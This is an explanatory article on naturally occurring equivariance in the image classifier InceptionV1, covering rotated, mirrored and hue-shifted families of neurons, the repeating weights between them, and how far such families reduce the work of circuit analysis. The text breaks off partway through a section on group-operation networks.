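# Naturally occurring equivariance in neural networks, and how it reduces the work of circuit analysis

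## What equivariance means for a set of neurons

A neural network trained to classify photographs tends to learn many versions of the same detector, which differ only in rotation, size, colour or left-right orientation. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) documented this in an image classifier, InceptionV1, and found that the weights connecting these detectors repeat in a matching pattern. The paper called this equivariance, a term from group theory, and argued that it makes a network much easier to understand, since an analyst who understands one version mostly understands the others.

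### The network and the project

InceptionV1 is a convolutional neural network, which processes an image in layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers called weights, and the network slides every filter across the layer's input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, sums the products, adds a constant and replaces any negative total with zero. This gives one map per filter of how strongly the filter responded at each place, and the stack of maps is the input to the next layer. "Neuron" here means one filter together with its map (engineers say "channel"), and each number in the map is the neuron's activation at that place. Training sets the weights by adjusting them until the network's answers agree with the labels on the training images.

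*Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced the network under the name GoogLeNet. It has 22 layers with weights and was trained on the competition version of ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Seven versions of it, with their predictions combined, won the 2014 ImageNet competition. The right category was missing from their top five predictions for 6.67 percent of the test images. Most of this section concerns an early layer, mixed3b, whose output for an image of 224 by 224 pixels is 480 maps of 28 by 28 cells.

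InceptionV1 is small and old by current standards. The Circuits project, a series of short articles that the online journal Distill began publishing in March 2020, studied it because it has only around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to go through one at a time. The project aimed to understand each neuron and the connections between them. Distill asked readers to treat the articles as early, exploratory research.

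*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the opening essay, made three claims that it labelled speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which are properties of the input that a neuron or a combination of neurons responds to. The second is that weights connect features in successive layers into circuits, and that people can read what a circuit computes from its weights. The third is that similar features and circuits appear in different networks. The essay also listed some patterns that recur across circuits, including equivariance, and called them motifs, a term borrowed from systems biology. The December article is about equivariance.

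### The definition

Let f be a function that takes an image and returns activations, and let G be a set of transformations, such as shifts or rotations. G has to be a group: performing one member after another amounts to a single member of the set, and for every member there is another that undoes it. Then f is equivariant with respect to G if, for every transformation g in G and every image x,

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

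In words, transforming the image and then computing the activations gives the same result as computing the activations and then transforming them. The symbol g acts on pixels on the left side of the equation and on activations on the right, and these may be quite different operations. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) write T for the first and T′ for the second, and require only that each set of operations combine in the same way as the transformations themselves.

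Invariance is the special case in which the operation on the activations does nothing, so that f(g·x) = f(x). It suits a classifier's final output, since a photograph of a dog still shows a dog when turned on its side, but an invariant layer discards information that later layers may need. Cohen and Welling point out that if features are invariant, later layers cannot determine whether the features are in the right spatial arrangement. Eye and snout detectors with no record of position would respond identically to a face and to a jumble of its parts. An equivariant layer preserves information about position or orientation, and a later layer can still discard that information.

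### From shifts to rotations

Translation, the shifting of an image sideways or up and down, is the standard example. Write I(y) for the brightness of the image at position y and w for the filter. The output of a convolutional layer at position x, before the constant and the clipping, is

Σ I(y) w(y − x), summed over all y.

If the image is shifted by t, the brightness at y becomes I(y − t), and the output at x becomes Σ I(y − t) w(y − x). Substituting z = y − t gives Σ I(z) w(z − (x − t)), which is the old output at x − t, so the whole map has moved by t. The constant and the clipping are the same at every position, so they do not change this result.

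This derivation holds for any values of w, before or after training, because the architecture applies the same weights at every position. This could be called designed equivariance. It is slightly inexact in a real network because shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame, and most networks also downsample their maps. In mixed3b, one cell corresponds to a step of eight pixels, so shifting the image by eight pixels moves the map by one cell, but a shift of three pixels doesn't correspond to a whole number of cells.

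Convolution does not guarantee the same for rotation. Cohen and Welling show that applying a filter to a rotated image is equivalent to applying the oppositely rotated filter to the original image and then rotating the resulting map. Unless the filter looks the same after rotation, the oppositely rotated filter produces a different map, so a single neuron's map is not equivariant to rotation. But if another neuron in the network has that rotated filter, the stack already contains the required map. Cohen and Welling note in passing that if an ordinary convolutional network learns rotated copies of a filter, the stack of maps is equivariant even though the individual maps are not.

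That remark, made four years before the Distill article, contains the basic idea of natural equivariance, which is equivariance that a network learns even though its architecture does not require it. It is a property of the set of neurons as a whole, not of any single neuron.

### Ten curve detectors

The Circuits researchers' most thoroughly studied case is a family of ten neurons in mixed3b. They use "family" to mean a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing. All ten neurons respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation.

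To apply the definition, Olah and colleagues choose one position in the image and let f(x) be the list of ten activations at that position. The group is Z₁₀, the ten rotations by multiples of 36 degrees. Each rotation g turns the image about the chosen position and permutes the list, moving each activation to the detector whose orientation matches the turned curve. Olah and colleagues say the family satisfies the equation "at least approximately".

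Four detectors spaced 90 degrees apart are enough to show the permutation. The numbers below are invented. Suppose a patch of the image contains a strong curve at 0 degrees and a fainter one at 90, and the detectors for those two orientations respond with 9 and 3.

| Image turned by | 0° detector | 90° detector | 180° detector | 270° detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
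| 180° | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| 270° | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Each quarter turn of the image moves every number one place to the right, with the last wrapping round to the front. A fourth turn restores the first row. Someone who knew only the first row could write down the other three without running the network again. A neuron in the next layer that added up the four activations would get 12 in every row, so it would be invariant to these rotations.

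The table describes only the centre of rotation. Elsewhere in the image, an activation moves to both a different neuron and a different place on the grid.

### How the researchers tested the family

Nothing in the architecture forces the ten neurons to be copies of one another, so researchers had to check whether they are. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves, two of which come from experiments that directly concern rotation.

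In one experiment, the researchers took ImageNet photographs that strongly excite one of the detectors, rotated them gradually, and recorded the activations of the whole family. As the first detector's activation fell, the next orientation's detector became more active, and so on around the circle. Plotted against the angle, each neuron's response forms a roughly bell-shaped bump centred on its own orientation. Together the bumps cover the circle, though less evenly than in the ideal case of ten equal steps. This is close to a direct check of the equation, but the radius, texture and lighting of a curve in a photograph are hard to control.

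So the researchers also drew their own curves, a method long used in visual neuroscience, and systematically varied the orientation and radius. The best of these simple drawings raised a detector's activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) repeated the test and found more curve features between the known orientations. Gorton explains that measuring in standard deviations shows how unusual such a strong activation is.

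The drawings showed that the detectors are selective for orientation but respond to curves across a range of radii. Tight curves excite a given detector over a wider range of orientations than shallow ones do, because a tight curve itself contains more orientations (a full circle contains all of them). A straight edge, which is a curve of infinite radius, produces a partial response within a narrow band of angles.

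The researchers also tested whether the neurons respond to curves in particular or to any shape with the right orientation. They drew sharp angles and rounded the corner step by step until it became an arc, and the strongest response grew with each step. Changing the colour of the shapes, or whether they were filled in, had little effect on the responses. Each neuron is therefore roughly invariant to colour and brightness, while the ten together are roughly equivariant to rotation.

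The equivariance is only approximate. Barely visible changes in a drawn curve could shift an activation by several standard deviations, so the responses are jagged at a fine scale.

The researchers also tested how curve detectors respond to ordinary images, where clear curves are rare. One of them labelled more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing the activations, for a single detector that fires in about 11 percent of cases. The patches that excited it strongly were reliably curves in the expected orientation, but in many that excited it weakly, the labeller noticed no curve. When the researchers weighted each case by the size of the activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the total. They attributed much of the remainder to labelling mistakes and to faint curves missed through fatigue, and closer inspection did reveal subtle curves in many of the patches.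 The result still leaves some doubt about what the neuron's weak responses mean, but much less about the strong responses, which the rotation experiment relies on.

### Other kinds of equivariance, and a looser use of the word

Permuting the activations of a set of transformed copies is only one way to satisfy the equation. The operation can also mix the activations. Suppose one neuron measures how brightness changes from left to right and another measures how it changes from bottom to top, in a layer that does not clip negative values. An edge that produces the activations (1, 0) will produce about (0.87, 0.5) after a turn of 30 degrees. The angle determines how the two values mix, so the pair is equivariant to rotation by any angle without a separate detector for each one. *Harmonic Networks* (2016) builds whole networks from such filters, called steerable filters, so that they need not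 learn multiple copies.

Ordinary networks show something similar. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for equivariance in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They observed that the definition alone is easy to satisfy. If a layer's activations contain enough information to reconstruct the image, a suitable operation always exists, because one can reconstruct the image, transform it, and recompute the activations. They therefore required the operation to be simple, in practice linear, and the same for every image, and they estimated it from data.

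Turning the test images upside down raised AlexNet's error rate from 43 to 75 percent. Inserting the learned operation to compensate brought the error back down to 43 percent when it was placed after the first convolutional layer, and to 51 percent after the fifth. For quarter turns, the errors were 44 and 53 percent. In the early layers, the best sparse operation tested on the upside-down images used 25 activations to predict each new one, where a pure permutation would need only one. AlexNet's layers thus change predictably when the image does, but this is not evidence that its neurons pair off as copies. This matters for explaining a network neuron by neuron, because a blend of 25 activations doesn't show which neuron corresponds to which, as a permutation would.

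Olah and colleagues also broaden the term to cover sets of neurons that don't meet the definition. Some families are missing members. If the 180-degree detector were missing from the table above, the first row would be 9, 3, 0 and the third 0, 0, 3. No reordering could turn one into the other, because only the first contains a 9. Other families vary in a way that does not form a group, or that does not correspond to a simple operation on an image. For instance, InceptionV1 has dog-head detectors that differ in snout length. No rule for moving pixels would lengthen the snout in every image, and lengthening it repeatedly soon produces something that is not a dog. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are not equivariance in the classical sense, but consider them essentially the same phenomenon.

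Detectors for short, medium and long snouts are perhaps equivariant in a looser sense, but that sense supports fewer inferences. Rotations compose, so if a quarter turn moves every activation along by one detector, a half turn must move it along by two, and this doesn't need a separate experiment. With snouts, we can't infer anything about the long-snout detector from how the short-snout detector relates to the medium one.

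## Families of features and the weights that repeat between them

Rotated copies are especially common in the early layers of InceptionV1, but Olah and colleagues also found features that vary in size, colour and left-right orientation, often in other parts of the network.

### Kinds of variation

Some rotating features repeat before a full turn. A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors repeat every 180 degrees, and detectors for hatched textures repeat every 90. With detectors spaced 45 degrees apart, a complete family would have eight members for curves, four for lines and two for hatch textures.

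Copies of different sizes usually sit in different layers. InceptionV1 has small circle detectors in its early layers and large ones in later layers. It also has curve detectors in four successive layers, as Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) report in *Curve Detectors*. Strictly, copies in different layers are not a family, since a family belongs to a single layer. Sizes also don't wrap around as angles do, so enlarging the largest circle doesn't lead back to the smallest.

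Features that differ in hue appear in later layers than one might expect. Colour centre-surround detectors, which respond to one hue in the middle of a patch and the opposite hue around it, have versions for different hues as late as the seventh or eighth layer.

In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs become common, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right. This is probably because mirroring a training photograph of a dog gives another ordinary-looking photograph, while turning it upside down does not. *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024) tested AlexNet by transforming an image and checking whether each neuron's map transformed in the same way. In the trained network, the match was best for left-right mirroring, worse for upside-down flips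 and worst for quarter turns. The match for left-right mirroring also improved with depth. Before training, the match differed less between left-right and upside-down flips.

That test compares each neuron only with itself, so two snout detectors that swap activations when an image is mirrored would count against equivariance. It shows that training favours left-right symmetry, but not how many mirrored pairs a network has. Farzmahdi and colleagues also trained networks on photographs of house numbers, half of them mirrored. When a mirrored 7 counted as a 7, the later layers learned to respond similarly to mirrored views of objects. When it counted as a separate category, they mostly did not, even though the images were identical, so the effect depends on the categories a network is trained to distinguish as well as on the images.

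The looser variations, such as snout length or human and dog versions of the same feature, appear once a layer has detectors for parts of animals. In a network trained on photographs of places, Olah and colleagues found neurons that differ in the camera perspective they respond to.

### When hue and rotation overlap

Colour-contrast detectors, which are common in the early layers, respond to one hue on one side of a patch and the opposite hue on the other. They vary in both hue and direction, so we can label each one by its first hue and the direction of that hue. For example, (red, left) means red on the left and cyan, the opposite of red, on the right.

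Moving the hue halfway round the colour wheel gives cyan on the left and red on the right. Turning the original detector by half a turn gives exactly the same thing. So

(hue + 180°, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180°).

Adding 180 degrees to both hue and orientation therefore gives the same detector, so every detector has two labels. For example, 8 hues and 8 orientations would give 64 labels but only 32 distinct features. Someone who treated hue and orientation as independent would expect 64 neurons and conclude that half the family was missing.

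The identity also implies that replacing every colour in a patch with its opposite should rearrange the family's activations in the same way as turning the patch upside down, and that doing both should leave them unchanged. This works only because the two hues are opposites. A detector for red on one side and grey on the other would have a single label, so the prediction would not apply to it.

### Reading the weights

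A network's weights produce the transformed copies of a feature. The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, indexed by horizontal offset, vertical offset, input neuron and output neuron. As Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights*, choosing one input neuron and one output neuron leaves a small grid of numbers that can be drawn as a picture. A positive number means that the input neuron's activity at that offset excites the output neuron, and a negative number means that it inhibits the output neuron.

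Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through a bottleneck, an intermediate layer with few neurons. The Circuits researchers usually multiply the weights on either side of it and ignore the clipping in between, which gives what they call expanded weights. Most of the grids described below show expanded weights, so they only approximate what the network computes.

### From unoriented inputs to oriented detectors

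The simplest case is a rotating family whose inputs do not rotate, which Olah and colleagues call an invariant-to-equivariant circuit. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) studies fifteen neurons in mixed3a, the layer before mixed3b. Each responds to fine detail on one side and coarser or smoother texture on the other, as when a sharply focused object is in front of a blurred background. Together, their preferred directions cover the full circle.

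Such a detector could get its direction from the previous layer, conv2d2, if that layer already contains detectors for a change of texture in a given direction. Or conv2d2 might contain only detectors for fine and coarse texture, which mixed3a then places side by side. The weights support the second explanation. The strongest inputs to each detector come from two clusters of neurons, and one cluster excites the detector on the side where the other inhibits it. All the detectors use the same two clusters.

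To check that the clusters were real, Schubert and colleagues used one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation. It approximates the weight from input neuron a to detector b at grid position p as a sum of two products:

W(p, a → b) ≈ S₁(p, b) · C₁(a) + S₂(p, b) · C₂(a).

C₁ and C₂ are lists of input neurons that act together, and their entries can't be negative. S₁ and S₂ give the spatial arrangement for each detector, and their entries can be positive or negative. One list turned out to represent high frequency (fine detail) and the other low frequency. Each list includes several neurons. In the high-frequency list, for example, the five largest entries range from 0.93 to 0.55.

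The researchers then tested the two combinations on artificial patterns, each with one frequency, drawn at many angles. The responses depended on the frequency and very little on the angle, as expected if the inputs are invariant to rotation. Each detector's two spatial grids are nearly opposite, with low frequency inhibiting the detector where high frequency excites it. Both grids rotate together from one detector to the next. The published grids cover six of the fifteen detectors.

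One exception is input neuron 181 in conv2d2. It already detects a contrast between textures, so one would expect its weights to form a stripe along the boundary, but they resemble those of an ordinary high-frequency neuron. Schubert and colleagues also concede that InceptionV1's bottleneck may have made the two factors unusually clear, because its structure resembles the factorisation. But they found similar pairs of factors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a residual network, some of which lack that bottleneck, so it can't be the whole explanation.

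### From oriented detectors back to unoriented ones

The reverse arrangement is an equivariant-to-invariant circuit, in which a family of neurons that detect the same feature at different orientations feeds a neuron that responds the same way however the image is rotated. For example, Olah and colleagues show green-purple contrast detectors combining into a detector for green surrounded by purple.

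The weights follow from the geometry of a green spot surrounded by purple. At the spot's right edge, green is on the left and purple on the right, so the detector for that arrangement should excite the centre-surround neuron from the right of the centre. At the top edge, purple is above green, so the detector for that arrangement should excite the neuron from above the centre. The weight grid therefore rotates with the detector. This is the transpose of the high-low pattern, because many rotated inputs feed one output instead of one input feeding many rotated outputs.

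Curves combine into circles in a similar way. The pattern that joins small curves into a small circle recurs in later layers, where large curves form a large circle, so the weights repeat across scale as well as rotation.

Some circuits discard only part of the orientation. A boundary detector in mixed3b responds to a vertical edge between textures whichever side has the fine detail, so its response changes much more when the image is rotated by 90 degrees than by 180. High-frequency neurons two layers back excite the detector in one arrangement and inhibit it in the other. Voss and colleagues show that these two effects cancel when the weights are multiplied out, so the grid of expanded weights shows almost no connection where there are two strong ones.

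### When both sides rotate

Equivariant-to-equivariant circuits are harder to read because both the inputs and the outputs change. Curve detectors in mixed3a feed the larger, cleaner ones in mixed3b. When an early and a late detector share an orientation, the positive weights between them trace the curve, so the late detector responds when short arcs line up along a longer one. When they face opposite ways, the weights along that curve are negative. This inhibition may help explain why the later detectors lack the early ones' weak response to curves turned by 180 degrees.

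The pattern of weights between two detectors depends on the difference between their orientations. If both detectors turn by the same amount, the grid of weights keeps its pattern and turns with them. Hue works in a similar way. Earlier detectors of the same hue excite a centre-surround detector, those of slightly different hues inhibit it, and those of very different hues connect to it with weights close to zero.

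A circuit can also be of different types under different transformations. Colour-contrast detectors of every hue excite a line detector when the colours change across the line and inhibit it when they change along it. The circuit is therefore equivariant-to-equivariant for rotation but equivariant-to-invariant for hue.

### One rule for all three

Olah and colleagues express the symmetry as a single equation:

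W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

Here a and b are neurons at particular positions in the image, and T is a transformation that maps each to its counterpart. If T is a shift, the equation describes the weight sharing of an ordinary convolution. If T is a rotation, it rotates the positions and also replaces each oriented detector with the one at the next orientation. For an unoriented neuron, only the position changes. The three types of circuit are therefore three cases of one rule, which some architectures impose by design and InceptionV1 follows approximately without that constraint.

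It takes only a few steps to see why the rule preserves equivariance from one layer to the next. Suppose the earlier layer is equivariant, so that after the image is transformed, each T(a) has the activation that a had before. The total arriving at b was originally

Σ W(a → b) · (activation of a), summed over all a.

After the transformation, the total input to T(b) is the sum over all a of W(T(a) → T(b)) times the new activation of T(a). By the rule, each of these weights equals W(a → b), and by assumption, the new activation of T(a) equals the old activation of a. The total is therefore the same as the one b received before. If b and T(b) also have the same bias, T(b) now has the activation that b had before, so the next layer is equivariant too.

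Four early and four late curve detectors, each set spaced 90 degrees apart, show how much repetition this implies. There are 16 pairs and so 16 grids. Call the grids from the early 0-degree detector A, B, C and D. The rule fixes all the others:

| Early detector | To late 0° | To late 90° | To late 180° | To late 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | B | C | D |
| 90° | D turned 90° | A turned 90° | B turned 90° | C turned 90° |
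| 180° | C turned 180° | D turned 180° | A turned 180° | B turned 180° |
| 270° | B turned 270° | C turned 270° | D turned 270° | A turned 270° |

The sixteen grids reduce to four patterns and a rotation. If each grid is 5 by 5, that leaves 100 weights to describe instead of 400. Pattern A, on the diagonal, is excitatory and connects detectors of the same orientation, while C is inhibitory and connects detectors of opposite orientations. A plain curve is its own mirror image, so if the rule also held for reflections, D would be the mirror image of B and three patterns would be enough.

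A grid of weights can be rotated exactly only by multiples of 90 degrees. With positions measured from the centre of the grid, a 90-degree turn moves the weight at (u, v) to (−v, u), which is another cell. A 36-degree turn moves the weight at (1, 0) to about (0.81, 0.59), which falls between cells, so the rotated grid has to be estimated by interpolating between neighbouring values. Dieleman, De Fauw and Kavukcuoglu (2016), in *Exploiting Cyclic Symmetry in Convolutional Neural Networks*, note that only the four right-angle rotations avoid this interpolation. Mirroring also avoids it, which makes eight exact transformations in all. Of the ten rotations that describe the curve family, only the half turn and no turn at all are exact. For the others, the rule could hold only approximately even if training had worked perfectly.

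### Dog heads facing left and right

Reflection gives the smallest nontrivial group, since mirroring twice restores the original. *Zoom In* describes a four-layer circuit in InceptionV1 with this symmetry. For three layers, the circuit has two parallel pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Earlier features excite later ones within each pathway, and each pathway inhibits the other. Both pathways then excite neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

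The rule reduces the four grids of weights between a left-right pair in one layer and a left-right pair in the next to two patterns, one within a pathway and one across pathways. The last step goes from equivariant neurons to an invariant one, and its weights flip as well. A head excites the final neuron over a region that extends in a different direction for each pathway, so that left-facing and right-facing snouts end up at the same point.

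Olah and colleagues found this surprising because the network could have used a cruder solution, responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout and ignoring the direction. Their account is still incomplete. Parts of heads also influence the final neurons by more direct routes, and *Zoom In* left for later the obvious test of editing the weights to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

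### How far the clean examples can be trusted

Olah and colleagues state that they selected the hue detectors because their circuit is straightforward, and that other hue detectors, such as those responding to a range from yellow to red, have more complicated weights. They chose the four curve detectors for their clean weights and even spacing. A family of ten spaced evenly at 36 degrees has no two members 90 degrees apart, so a set of four at right angles is unrepresentative.

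The selected examples show that the pattern exists, but not how common it is or how closely a typical pair of neurons follows the rule, and the article measures neither. The researchers also concentrate on the largest weights. Voss and colleagues say that a long tail of small weights goes unexamined and that they do not know how much those weights matter. The high-low frequency detectors are better evidence because the two clusters of inputs served the whole family and the factors also appeared in other networks.

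A stronger check is to build the circuit by hand. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights themselves, using the main ideas they had learned from studying InceptionV1. The resulting neurons responded to drawn curves much as the natural ones do, across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the described mechanism is enough to detect curves, though the natural weights may contain more than this mechanism.

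Averaging over a whole layer avoids the problem of selection but reveals less. *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) reports that, in various networks, the mean of all the grids in a layer tends to be symmetric about its centre. Complete sets of rotated copies would produce such a mean, but so could many unrelated grids whose irregularities cancel out.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some repetition. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) proved that under certain conditions, a network that is equivariant as a whole must have equivariant layers. Suppose, for example, that a classifier gives the same answer for every image and its mirror image. Mirroring all its first-layer filters then leaves its answers unchanged, so two sets of weights compute the same function. The theorem assumes that the weights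 are identifiable, which in the simplest case means that two such sets can differ only in the order of their neurons. The mirrored filters must therefore be the original filters in a different order, so each filter either has a mirrored partner or is symmetric itself.

Shahverdi and colleagues saw this in small networks trained on tiny photographs, with a penalty for treating mirrored images inconsistently. When the first layer used the tanh function, most of its filters were symmetric or came in mirrored pairs, some with the sign reversed. The pattern was less clean with GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU in InceptionV1, because such functions allow more ways of computing the same thing.

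Mathematicians have only partial results on identifiability for clipping itself. A classifier of upright photographs is also not equivariant to rotation as a whole, so the theorem could at best explain InceptionV1's mirrored pairs. The rotated copies probably have a more local cause. Dieleman and colleagues point out that edges occur at every angle even in upright pictures, so a network that has to detect them will often learn the same filter in several orientations.

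## Why one analysis could stand for many neurons

The Circuits researchers wanted to explain every neuron in InceptionV1. *Curve Detectors* expresses the hope that people could completely reverse engineer a network if its neurons and their connections were meaningful. The symmetry matters to this project mainly because it could save a lot of work.

Olah and colleagues don't set out the argument step by step, but it seems to run as follows:

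1. Many neurons belong to families.
2. The members of a family have the same wiring, up to the transformation that relates them.
3. So an account of one member, together with the transformation, is an account of them all.
4. Finding a family and checking its members costs less than analysing every member from scratch.
5. Families cover enough of the network for the saving to matter.

If the wiring of curve detectors matches exactly, anything true of one is true of the others with the angles changed, so one explanation can cover them all. The hand-built curve detectors in *Curve Circuits*, which rest on a few core ideas, give this some support.

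Olah and colleagues compare analysing equivariant neurons to reverse engineering a computer program. Compilers often inline functions, which means they replace a call to a function with a copy of its code. The same instructions may then appear in dozens of places, but a reader who recognises them has to work them out only once. Unlike a compiler, training doesn't guarantee that all the copies come from one original.

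Olah and colleagues also compare themselves with neuroscientists, who face tens of thousands of copies of each visual feature, one for each place in the field of view. A convolutional network has a single neuron for all those places. In mixed3b, whose maps have 784 cells each, an analyst has 480 neurons to explain instead of 376,320 separate detectors. The researchers consider this one of their biggest and least discussed advantages, and a key reason why a systematic understanding of InceptionV1 is plausible. Rotated copies of a feature offer a smaller saving of the same kind, but the architecture does not guarantee it.

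### How much work families save

A simple model shows what the saving depends on. The model and its figures are illustrative. Suppose N neurons fall into families of average size k. Let a full analysis of one neuron cost 1 unit, and let c be the cost of finding and checking one family member. Analysing every neuron costs N. Analysing one neuron per family and checking all the members costs

N/k + cN.

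The second figure is smaller only if c is less than 1 − 1/k. For mirrored pairs, the saving disappears once a check takes half as much work as an analysis, and for families of eight, once it takes seven eighths as much.

The first five layers of InceptionV1, which the Circuits researchers call early vision, have 1,056 neurons. If all of them belonged to families, the total cost in full analyses would be:

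| Average family size | Check costs 0.05 | Check costs 0.25 | Check costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 581 | 792 | 1,056 |
| 4 | 317 | 528 | 792 |
| 8 | 185 | 396 | 660 |

As families get larger, each additional neuron adds less to the savings, because every neuron still has to be checked. If a check takes 5% of the work of a full analysis, even a very large family cannot reduce the total work by more than a factor of 20.

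The work a check takes depends on what it has to rule out. Rotating photographs is quick, since one set of images tests all ten curve detectors at once. Labelling more than 800 image patches by hand was slow and covered only one detector. If every member needed hand labelling, c would approach 1, and treating the neurons as a family would save almost no work. But the rotation test is more likely to miss an irregular member, because it measures how the neurons respond to curves, and a neuron that also responds to something unrelated could pass it.

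The saving also depends on how thorough the analyses are. The Circuits researchers devoted two articles to the ten curve detectors, but gave many other early neurons only a few minutes. Confirming that a neuron belongs to a family may also take a few minutes, so families save little work when the analysis is that brief. They help most when people want to study neurons as closely as the curve detectors were studied.

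Families reduce the number of connections to explain by the same factor. The 16 grids between two sets of four curve detectors reduce to four patterns. Similarly, the 100 grids between two families of ten would reduce to ten patterns if the weight-symmetry rule held exactly.

### How much of the network the families cover

Olah and colleagues write that in early vision "the vast majority of features seem to be equivariant" to rotation, hue, scale or some combination of these, but this is an impression rather than a count. They sorted all 1,056 neurons into groups, but described the sorting as ad hoc and some of the groups as categories of convenience. Neurons in the same group may be similar without being transformed copies of one another. Sorting was hardest in mixed3b, which contains nearly half of the neurons. Many neurons there are too complex to describe as edges or textures but don't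 detect a particular object either.

Early vision is only about a tenth of the network. If every early neuron belonged to a family of eight, checks took no work, and all neurons were equally hard to analyse, the number of early analyses would fall from 1,056 to 132. But the total for a network of 10,000 neurons would fall only to 9,076, a saving of 9 percent.

Mirrored pairs, which are common in the middle layers, save less work than large families do. Even if every neuron outside early vision had a mirrored partner, which is a very generous assumption, the total would fall only to 4,604, slightly less than half the original. The looser families, such as dog heads with different snout lengths, help less because they support fewer inferences. The argument is therefore much stronger for early vision than for the whole network.

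Reducing the work of analysis matters more in larger networks. Language models contain millions of neurons and probably even more features. An essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives examples of families mostly from vision. According to the essay, similar families probably exist in language models but have been much harder to find there because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons.

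### Building the symmetry into the architecture

If an architecture forces the copies to be identical, there is no need to check that they are. Convolution does this for shifted copies. Olah and colleagues describe how researchers often noticed repeated filters and then designed networks that no longer had to learn them separately.

When a network without convolution learns a visual task, its first layer develops many Gabor filters, small striped patterns that respond to edges. The same filter appears at many positions, angles and sizes. Convolution provides the copies at different positions automatically, so the network can learn from far fewer examples. But the first layer of a convolutional network still contains copies that differ in angle, size and colour. A 2011 paper by Bergstra, Courville and Bengio, subtitled "One Gabor to Rule Them All", went further with a model that shifted, rotated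 and scaled a single Gabor filter.

Later designs extended the idea to deeper layers through group convolution. In an ordinary convolution, the weight between input position y and output position x depends only on the difference y − x. Group convolution replaces the positions with members of a group. For rotations and shifts, each member g or h specifies both a position and an orientation, and the output at g is

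Σ F(h) w(g⁻¹h), summed over all h.

F(h) is the input at h, and g⁻¹h is the step from g to h, measured from the position and orientation of g. Applying the same transformation t to both g and h leaves the step unchanged, because (tg)⁻¹(th) = g⁻¹t⁻¹th = g⁻¹h. The weight depends only on this step, so it is also unchanged, and the weight-symmetry rule holds by construction.

Deriving the correct weight sharing without this formula is surprisingly difficult because rotations and shifts don't commute. Shifting a shape to the right and then rotating the picture puts the shape in a different place from rotating first and then shifting. In 2012, one of the article's authors took part in many whiteboard conversations in which researchers got this wrong.

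### A network with sixteen forced rotations

If InceptionV1's families are real, we might expect a network that has to use rotated copies to learn similar families. Olah and colleagues tested this by training a network on ImageNet with an architecture loosely based on InceptionV1. They forced half of its neurons into sets of 16 rotated copies and made the other half invariant to rotation.

In mixed3b, Olah and colleagues found counterparts of several large families from InceptionV1, including curve detectors, boundary detectors, detectors for fur that parts in a particular direction, and divot detectors, which respond to sharp curves that stick out. They regard this as a successful prediction, and a valuable one because qualitative researchers can easily fool themselves.

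The result suggests that these features are useful for processing photographs and were not just an accident of one training run. It doesn't show that InceptionV1's own copies match, since the new network's copies were identical by design. The article also didn't measure how similar the features were or count the InceptionV1 families that had no counterpart. The authors called the network's test accuracy "abysmal" and attributed this to having made no effort to tune it. A network that classifies badly can still learn good curve detectors, but it is weak evidence about what an accurate network with this design would learn.

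Olah and colleagues hope that the right equivariant architecture could make early vision another order of magnitude simpler, and so easy to understand. If all 1,056 neurons belonged to families of 16, only 66 analyses would be needed. But neurons that are already invariant to rotation don't form such families, so each still needs its own analysis. A tenfold reduction would require about 96 percent of the neurons to be in families of 16. With half the neurons in families, as in the network they trained, the number of analyses would fall only to 561. Forcing copies in hue and scale as well could make the families larger and reduce the number further.

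The gain also looks smaller when compared with what natural families already offer. In the illustrative model, families of eight reduce 1,056 analyses to 185 when checks take little work, and removing the checks would leave 132. The difference is large only if checking takes a lot of work. The analyst would also be explaining the redesigned network, which helps with understanding InceptionV1 only to the extent that the two networks have learned the same things.

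### Measuring the saving with proofs

Much smaller networks allow a more exact test of whether a learned symmetry saves work. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studies networks with one hidden layer that learn to combine two members of a group. Its main example is S₅, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Given two rearrangements x and y, the network must output their product x⋆y, the single rearrangement with the same effect as the two combined.

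There are 14,400 possible inputs, and for each one the network scores all 120 possible answers. That makes 1,728,000 scores. Wu and colleagues found that the score of an answer z depends, at least approximately, only on

x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹.

This expression has only 120 possible values, so 120 numbers can describe all the scores. When z is the correct answer, the expression always equals the identity, the rearrangement that moves nothing. The network is therefore right on every input if the identity has the highest of the 120 numbers. Nothing in the architecture requires this symmetry, so it is a case of natural equivariance.

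The symmetry comes from families of neurons. In the main example, a family is built on five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, which the group rearranges in the same way as the five objects. For each ordered pair of these vectors, b and b′, there is a neuron (sometimes several that act as one) with the activation

ReLU[b·ρ(x)a − a·ρ(y)b′].

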